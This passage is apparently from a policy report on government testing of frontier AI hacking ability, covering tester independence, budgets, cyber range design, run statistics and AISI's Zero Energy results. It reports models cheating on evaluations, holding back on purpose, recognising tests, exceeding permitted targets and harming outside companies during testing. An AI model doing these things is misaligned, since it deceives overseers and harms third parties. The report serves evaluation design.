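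The best evidence on this problem comes from audits of factory pollution. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), some factories kept choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. An AI test is also harder to repeat than a smokestack reading if the developer has changed the model since the first test. Still, the results suggest that a government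 should choose the tester itself, even if the developer pays.

Publicly funded testers can also come under pressure, because a developer can stop giving them access. AISI and CAISI take no fees from the companies they test, but both need those companies' consent to see the next model early, and a company could refuse after a harsh report. I know of no public evidence that either has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if they had. A long agreement would reduce the pressure if it covered several future models and the developer could not end it because of an unfavourable result. Requiring the agency to announce whenever a developer withdraws access would also help.

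Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The leading developers would fund it, and it would test models that they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who helped set up CAISI's predecessor, objects that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Voluntary participation seems a bigger problem than the funding. If every developer paid a fixed levy and the body picked the testers, no company could punish a bad result by withholding its fee, but a company could still withhold its model as long as testing was voluntary.

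Taylor prefers to use the government's buying power, and cites the programme through which NIST has validated encryption products since 1995. Companies in that programme pay private laboratories to test their products, but NIST accredits the laboratories and, with its Canadian partner, reviews their reports. This is a reasonable answer to the payment problem for products that agencies plan to buy. Such a programme would not help much with an alarming announcement, because companies have sometimes waited more than a year for the review.

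When officials have to rely on a tester whom the developer pays, they can ask for three things before they read the result:

- A right to publish, with a short list of permitted redactions and a right to say publicly that the developer made them. METR has roughly these terms at Anthropic.
- A statement of the terms, including who paid, what other business the tester has with the developer, which version it received, how many days it had, and who saw the draft.
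- A second tester, chosen by somebody else, who repeats at least part of the work.

METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and credits for running models. Accepting these creates a smaller conflict of interest than charging a fee, and it is avoidable because the computing for many tests now costs very little.

### The research-centre proposal

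Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres to check the NSA's judgements under Executive Order 14409. These centres are usually run by universities or nonprofits and work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four candidates: a national security centre run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

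The Defense Department would designate the centres, which would assess the evaluation standards and act as an independent check between the developers and the agencies. Agencies with clearance would still make the final decision. Liu takes this division of work from FedRAMP, under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. She also wants NIST to publish the missing criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

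The proposal has several strengths. The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the Defense Department, so the government would not have to create them. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They can also pay more than the civil service. The Department of Energy has used one of its own laboratories in a similar way. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a facility that evaluates models for running and planning the electricity grid. This work differs from measuring hacking ability but needs some of the same equipment.

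But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department under scrutiny would choose its own assessors. The NSA itself sponsors one of her candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing. These centres would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but much less independent of the agency whose judgement they would check. Letting the Energy or Commerce Department designate at least one centre would help.

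Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, and considers both manageable. The time could be a problem, given the order's 30-day limit. The centre would probably have to test at the same time as the NSA, instead of reviewing the agency's work afterwards. That would also be a better check, since two teams that work separately are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

### New York's programme and state audit laws

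In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* called the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, runs the tests. More than 80 scientists from around the state will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says they will check whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, a co-chair of the centre, also wants to study how to stop agents from escaping their test environments.

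The centre began with a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Tom Secunda, who leads the donors, co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg and chairs Empire AI's board. He is not a frontier AI developer, so the gift creates no obvious conflict of interest, but the centre should disclose any later gift from a frontier AI developer.

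The main weakness, as Engadget points out, is that the researchers can study only what companies make public. If a developer says it has built a model too dangerous to sell, the centre will have no model to test. New York's RAISE Act will help somewhat from 1 January 2027, when large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The researchers can use those documents to work out what to look for, but the Act does not require companies to give them access to a model.

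New York thus has the opposite problem from CAISI, which has access to unreleased models but little money. An agreement could help both. The university's scientists could build tasks and measure older models as a baseline, and CAISI could then run the same tasks on unreleased ones.

Some states have considered requiring outside audits instead. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, is weaker on this point. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were. A 2025 Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have an outside auditor check each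 year whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol.

An audit of this kind doesn't establish what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its protocol, even though the tests were too easy to reveal anything. An audit law does give officials records that somebody has already checked, including the dates, the model versions and the exceptions that managers approved. This could save weeks when an alarming claim appears. But a law that leaves the developer to choose and pay its auditor recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

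### Budgets, staff and the competition for both

AISI is probably the best staffed of the civilian government testers. DSIT, its parent department, said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT's (2026) main spending tables for 2026–27 don't list AISI separately, and the usual figure for its budget, about £66 million a year, dates from 2025. Not all of AISI's money pays for testing, since it also lists more than £15 million in research grants among its work.

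CAISI has far less. Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 financial year, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. That amount is a maximum, so CAISI was not guaranteed all of it. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists CAISI's budget as $11.0 million and sets out a request to raise it to $28.0 million the next year. The slides give no headcount, but if each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for equipment or contractors.

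The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI would be growing inside a shrinking organisation. NIST had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025. Some members of Congress want more funding, and *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) requests full funding for NIST's AI work, including testing and evaluation.

The EU AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of them on safety, to evaluate models, write guidance, answer companies and prepare legal cases. The Commission therefore invited bids in 2025 for roughly €9 million of outside technical assistance on AI safety, covering subjects such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

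These sums look small beside what developers spend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, CAISI's whole annual budget would rent that many chips for about a day and a half. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a tester does not have to train a model and usually runs it on the developer's own computers.

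The gap in pay matters more. In 2025 the ordinary American civil service scale stopped at $195,200, and AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs with salaries starting above $300,000, excluding shares. Agencies evidently attract some very good people by offering interesting work, early access to new models and a public purpose. But an agency should expect developers to hire away some of the testers it has trained. It should require former staff to wait before working on a model they recently judged, and document its methods well enough for their replacements to use them.

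### What one test costs

Preparing a test can take far more work than running it. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy cyber range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168 per attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, 12 runs come to about $2,000.

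AISI has not said how many people built the range. If five specialists worked on it full-time, at $200,000 a year each, their time cost about $417,000, roughly 200 times as much as the computing. A single engineer would have cost about $83,000, or 40 times as much as the computing.

Building a realistic test network, or range, is slow because it needs many parts that a simple hacking exercise can leave out, including several operating systems, internal barriers and working security software. Ghanem says the ranges on the market did not suit AISI because most suppliers had built them to train people or to test older kinds of AI. He also suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks. An agency could normally spread the cost of a range over years of tests, but a model beat AISI's range, Zero Energy, the first time the institute used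 it. AISI can still use Zero Energy to measure weaker models and compare developers, but it already needs a harder range to distinguish between the strongest models. If each range lasts only a few months, an agency has to start building the next one while it is still using the last.

Testing also takes expert time to set up the harness, watch for faults, read what the model did and decide whether a success was real. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, and one model found a serious chain of weaknesses for under £150. Searching the source code was easy to set up, but it took more human time than any other method because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps testers follow an agent's work. It should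 reduce the reading, but people still have to judge the results.

**Computing.** GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. An agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at every step, so most of the input is probably cached. Without the caching discount, the same run would have cost at least $585. Prices also vary widely between models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85, $46 or $1.19, depending on the model. At these prices, cost is not a good reason for an agency to leave out a baseline comparison.

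Computing costs more when success is rare, because testers need more runs. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at Zero Energy's median price. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough and directs computing to where uncertainty remains high.

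**Secure facilities.** A tester who uses the developer's servers needs a sealed network and well-protected passwords. One who holds the model's weights also needs guarded hardware, and classified tests need an approved building and cleared staff. The cost varies too much with the building and the level of secrecy for a single figure to be useful. Saving money on security is risky because AISI tests models with the developers' filters off. After an incident in July, AISI also acknowledged that it had deliberately given models access to the internet. OpenAI says AISI told it in August that agents had gone beyond the permitted targets. AISI published an account of its security changes on 1 October and said that work remained.

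Adding a second tester is affordable because computing costs so little. If AISI shared Zero Energy with CAISI, CAISI could repeat all 12 runs for another $2,000 and a few weeks of staff time. But it would inherit any fault in the range, such as the router error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A repeat would therefore check how AISI ran and scored the test, but not whether the network was fair.

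### Which shortages money can fix

Tokens are the easiest thing to buy. An agency with an account and a budget can run a public model the same day, and it can pay for its own use instead of accepting credits from the company it is testing. It can also hire a security firm within days if it already has a standing contract. Without one, ordinary government purchasing could take longer than the whole test.

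Higher pay helps with recruitment, but slowly. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and needed nearly two years to pass 100, even though it had more money and freer hiring rules than most agencies. Security clearances commonly take months, and new employees need more time to learn why an odd result might be a fault in the test harness. If Congress gave CAISI its full $28 million tomorrow, the centre would probably spend much of the first year hiring, so the money would help more with testing claims made in 2028 than those made next month.

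Ranges and secure buildings take months to build, almost regardless of budget. Teams can build several ranges at once, and contractors can do more of the routine work, but someone still has to attack each network before the test to find mistakes. An agency can save time by keeping a secret reserve of unused tasks.

No budget can buy access to an unreleased model that its developer will not share, or give AISI the legal power to demand one.

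## Designing and running a test of hacking ability

The choices testers make before the first run determine much of what a hacking test can prove. They choose the tasks and the starting position, switch off the safeguards, and fix the harness and the budget. Then they run older models under the same conditions, repeat each test, read the records of what the model did, and write down what the result doesn't establish. AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and May 2026, and of OpenAI's Astra models later that year, show how these choices affect the results.

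### Tasks, starting positions and what counts as success

The tasks have to match the claim. If a developer claims its model is good at one skill, such as finding flaws in code, short tasks are enough. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and breaking into websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But a model could do well on all 95 and still be unable to find its way through a company network, so a claim about attacking companies needs a cyber range.

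AISI used two ranges in April. The Last Ones simulates a small company network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power plant.

The builders of The Last Ones deliberately left a route to the goal, so testers know the task is possible and can count how many steps a model completes. But a network with a deliberate weakness is easier to attack than one whose owners have tried to remove every weakness. Zero Energy, the range AISI used for the Astra models, has no planted route. A success there is more impressive, but a failure is harder to interpret because the network might have no way in.

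Testers also decide whether the model starts outside the network or inside it, and if inside, whether it has an employee's login. Starting inside is a sensible way to find out how much damage an intruder could do, but it cannot show that the model could have got in. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access in April and limited its conclusion to systems that an attacker had already entered. If officials need to know about both stages, testers should run them separately, because a failed attempt to get in doesn't show what the model could have done inside.

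A computer should be able to check whether the model succeeded. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* explains that a model had to supply the correct password hash, a scrambled form of a password, for an administrator account in Zero Energy. The hash is either right or wrong, so nobody has to argue about whether the model took control. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints, so the test fits a claim that a model can hack without human help.

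### Safeguards, harness and budget

Leaving the safeguards on during a test of ability could reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal counts as a failure, so the more capable model might get the lower score. Before the scored runs, testers should give the model a few tasks that the public version would refuse, to confirm that its safeguards are off. If the claim is about the public product, they should also test that version and report the results separately.

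When a model's safeguards are off, testers have to add their own protections. For Zero Energy, AISI ran the test without internet access and monitored the models separately to keep their actions within the test's limits.

The harness should give the model the tools a competent attacker would have. Testers can adjust it on practice tasks, but they should not change it once the scored runs begin, because they may end up with a harness that improves results on only one range. AISI has published its testing framework, Inspect, so other agencies can build on it. Using one harness for every model makes comparisons simpler, though a model may do better with the harness its developer designed for it. If there is time, testers should try both.

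In April, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels of short tasks, 50 million on the two harder levels, and 100 million on the ranges. AISI has since shown that raising these limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. One likely reason is that newer models make better use of long runs, so a low limit hides some of their advantage.

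The token limit should be at least as high as the number of tokens a plausible attacker would use. Testers should also report the score at several points before the limit, as AISI did for The Last Ones. If the score stops rising halfway through, more tokens would probably not have helped. In April, the score was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI's result was a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

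### Running older models alongside

The baseline comparison should include the best freely available model as well as the developer's previous one. In July AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An agency that compares a new model only with its predecessor would miss how close open-weight models are, and could overestimate how long restricting the new model would keep the ability from attackers.

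The older models need to be tested under the same conditions as the new one. AISI only partly met this standard in April. It ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on The Last Ones ten times each with the full 100 million tokens. Four older models got five full-length runs each, and two still older ones, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, were limited to 10 million tokens. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so five failures alone would be weak evidence that a model is worse than Mythos Preview. The ranking is probably right, though, because the older models also completed fewer steps on average.

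Testers should also compare a new range with an existing one by running the same models on both. AISI once did this with seven models and 122 runs in total, which is eight or nine runs per model on each range if they were spread evenly. If the two ranges rank familiar models in very different orders, testers should find out why before relying on the new one.

### The results for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level short tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

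Mythos finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, since the other three completed all 32. That is only a little further than an average Opus 4.6 run, so the three complete runs account for most of the difference between the two models.

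Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems without human help. AISI did not extend this conclusion to larger or better-defended systems because its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have alerted a real security team.

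AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards shows why small differences in scores are weak evidence. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap of 2.8 points. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in April, so its own score had fallen by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance or a change in the tasks or set-up. The two models' lead over GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%, is much more believable.

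In May AISI tested Mythos Preview again, using a newer checkpoint, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in its earlier test, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI repeated that these results did not show how models would perform against defended company networks.

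### What ten runs can show

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its attempts at the same task differ. One run may follow a good lead early, while another wastes hours on a bad one. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate may therefore not be 30%.

Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates reasonably consistent with the result. The method used to calculate these intervals should produce ones that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For small numbers of runs, testers should use the exact method, which works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. The common shortcut of assuming a bell curve is unreliable with ten runs.

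AISI's result on The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10 attempts, is compatible with any true success rate in the exact interval of about 7% to 65%. Rates outside that range are hard to believe because a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

Even a success rate of 7%, the bottom of that interval, would be dangerous for a weakly defended company, because an attacker using the model would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

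The May result of 6 in 10 has an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with April's. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The retest is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. But no model had ever completed Cooling Tower, so even one genuine success there shows that a model can do it.

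More attempts would narrow the interval. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%. But at Mythos Preview's prices, 100 attempts that used their full budgets would cost between $250,000 and $1.25 million before any discount. Officials rarely need an interval that narrow to decide whether a claim is broadly true.

If testers stop at the first success, a model that succeeds once in three attempts can look better than it is, so they need to fix the number of runs in advance. They also need a rule for runs that break down for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, as the Zero Energy test shows.

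### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's summary of AISI's technical report, the corporate, management and research parts of the company each have their own system for managing accounts and permissions. Staff log in once to reach several services, administrators must use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. The models began on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

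Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays an account that the NCSC reviewed the range's design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. That forecast is useful evidence because it shows AISI thought the range was hard before it saw the scores.

AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

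| Model | Range and date | Complete runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, published in December | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, published in December | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

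Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹². Setting this equal to 2.5% gives *p* ≈ 0.74, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A model that fails a quarter of the time would have about a 3% chance of producing the same result.

The interval for GPT-6 Astra leaves out the run that broke down. This is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the result would have been 11 of 12, with an interval of about 62% to just under 100%. AISI disclosed the lost run, so readers can judge whether leaving it out was fair.

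Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had only five attempts, two equally good models would produce a result where all twelve successes were Astra's only about once in 6,000 times. Astra's successes also show that the network had a way in, so Sol's failures reflect a real difference between the models under the conditions of the test.

Both Astra models solved every completed run, but they differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, at OpenAI's public prices. The headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to a typical attempt, but an attacker who can afford to run several copies of the model at once would only need the first one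 to finish, so the fastest time is worth reporting too.

Diario TI reported that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. That does not include time to build the range, which already existed. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once.

SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* credits the company with earlier AISI ranges. The company also works with OpenAI, and announced in June that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security companies (SpecterOps, 2026). Nothing public suggests that this affected the result. But a developer that learned details of a range before the test could prepare its model for it, so a test report should disclose such a tie and explain who had access to the design.

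### Reading the records

A score shows whether a model succeeded. To learn how it succeeded or failed, testers have to read the transcript, which records the model's commands, their results and its visible reasoning. Nobody can read every transcript in full when a run uses more than 70 million tokens, so testers need software such as AISI's Transect to find the passages worth reading.

Evaluators should first read the record of every success, because it may have come from a mistake in the range or from cheating, which AISI says it has found in all its hacking evaluations. They should then read a sample of the failures. If a model failed because a tool crashed or the model refused, the run is weak evidence of its ability. If the model was one step from the goal when its tokens ran out, a larger token budget might have changed the result. Ideally, two people classify the same runs separately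 and settle any differences before anyone announces a score.

In the Zero Energy runs, AISI found behaviour that it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Given only the goal, the Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This is better evidence of independent problem-solving than a score alone, since a model could also score well by trying a long list of known methods. Whether the behaviour is new is partly a matter of judgement, though, and another agency would need the transcripts to check.

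The models also benefited from a misconfigured router on the range. It let them reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, although they still had no login. AISI's review had missed the error, and a score of 12 out of 12 could not have revealed it, because a success that skips the first stage counts the same as one that completes it.

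AISI said the mistake was starting the models from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in. AISI says the next version of the test will isolate the network better and start models both inside and outside it.

### What the intervals leave out

The 74–100% interval estimates only how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed if AISI ran it on Zero Energy many more times with the same harness, budget and router error. It accounts for luck between runs but not for the differences between Zero Energy and a bank's network, because all 12 runs attacked the same network.

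A thousand attempts on Zero Energy would narrow the interval to within a few percentage points, but every attempt would have the same router error and the same lack of defenders. To estimate what share of company networks a model could break into, testers would need many different networks, chosen to represent the ones companies use. If a model then broke into 3 of 10 randomly chosen networks, with one attempt at each, the 7–65% interval would be an estimate of its success rate on networks of that kind.

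AISI has only one such network, so readers have to judge the differences one by one. The effects in this table are judgements, and AISI has not measured them.

| How Zero Energy differs from a real company | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The router error gave the models access to internal servers | Makes the attack easier |
| No person or AI system watched for intruders and responded | Easier |
| AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation | Easier |
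| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| The network had no neglected old systems and no real users to make mistakes | Makes the attack harder |
| The models had no internet access and no human attacker to guide them | Harder |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |

The absence of defenders is probably the most important difference. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no team to notice odd activity, disconnect computers and reset passwords. Fifteen hours is a long time to stay unnoticed in a well-monitored network, and the test didn't measure whether a model could do that. The models also had no reason to avoid detection, and they might have behaved differently if AISI had told them to. To test this, AISI would need a range with a working security team, and it would have to report both whether the model succeeded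 and how long the team took to notice the attack.

Some real networks would be easier targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Both statements can be true because security varies greatly between companies.

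AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is a reasonable description of the models' ability in the simulation, since a better harness, more tokens or human guidance could all improve the results. It would be misleading to apply it to real companies, where the models could succeed less often than on Zero Energy if people are watching for attacks. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test can't settle claims about that.

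### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on its own scale, where "Critical" is the level above "High". In August 2026, it said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, which meant it lacked the evidence to settle the question. It later rated both Astra models Critical.

OpenAI says that a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

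AISI's researchers said their findings supported the conclusion that both models met the threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The findings support the second route to the threshold, because the models had only a general goal and no human help, AISI judged their approach to be new, and the target was well protected by the standards of earlier ranges. But the attack fits the words "from start to finish" less well, because the router error let the models skip the first stage. It is also debatable whether a network without defenders counts as a well-protected target.

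Zero Energy provides little evidence for the first route, because it is one simulated network and that route's definition refers to many real systems. Irregular's tests on real products provide some evidence. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. These results do not show that the model fully meets the definition, which requires working exploits for flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's rating does not depend on the first route, since either route is enough.

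A government can therefore accept that OpenAI had good grounds for the rating, but the test did not show that the models can break into a defended company from the internet. It also did not measure whether a customer could use the released product in this way, because AISI tested the models with the safeguards off. OpenAI measured its 91.5% refusal rate itself, on its own set of requests, and testers would have to attack the public version to find out how well its safeguards work.

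## How a test can mislead or cause harm

Even a well-planned test can give the wrong answer. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, all based on the same set of runs. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest. Tests can also cause harm. Between April and July, models being tested broke into several companies and tried to trick members of the public, none of whom were involved in the tests.

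A test error that understates a model's capabilities could lead a government to ignore a real danger, and one that overstates them could lead to a needless ban. The table lists the main errors of both kinds.

| Error | Effect on the result | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harness or settings | Too low | The score jumps when testers change the harness | Run the developer's recommended set-up beside a standard one |
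| Budget too small | Too low | The score is still rising at the limit | Extend some runs and report scores at several budgets |
| The model recognises the test | Usually makes it look safer | Its reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes with the realism of the task | Vary the realism and compare with records of ordinary use |
| The model holds back on purpose | Too low | It does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills | Test matched pairs of tasks, and fine-tune if the developer allows it |
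| Leaked answers | Too high | It does much better on published tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty | Write new tasks and keep them secret |
| Faulty scoring | Either way | People who mark a sample by hand disagree with the automatic score | Feed the scoring program known right and wrong answers first |
| Cheating | Too high | The right answer appears without the work that should lead to it | Read every success, close the loophole and run the task again |
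| Easy environment | Too high | Weak models succeed too, or strong ones use a route nobody planned | Have people attack the environment first |

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games don't involve hacking, but they show unusually clearly how much a harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

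ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but that does not explain the gap. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

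Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a little. When a model scores worse with more of something that should help, testers should suspect the set-up, though the drop could also be due to chance. A large computing bill also does not prove that testers got the best out of a model. At the "max" setting, the Standard run cost about $26,000, while the Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost about $17,000.

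OpenAI had already complained about this in July, when it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra make the complaint believable.

ARC Prize sensibly uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. An official who wants to know what a skilled attacker could get from Astra should give more weight to its higher score, 99.9%, because the attacker can use OpenAI's features too. But it is a mistake to compare two models using scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own reporting made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored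 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

Agencies can reduce this error by asking the developer how to run the model well. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide written for outside assessors. An agency could also ask for the developer's own scores on a few harmless tasks and check that it can reproduce them before starting the real test.

### When the model recognises a test

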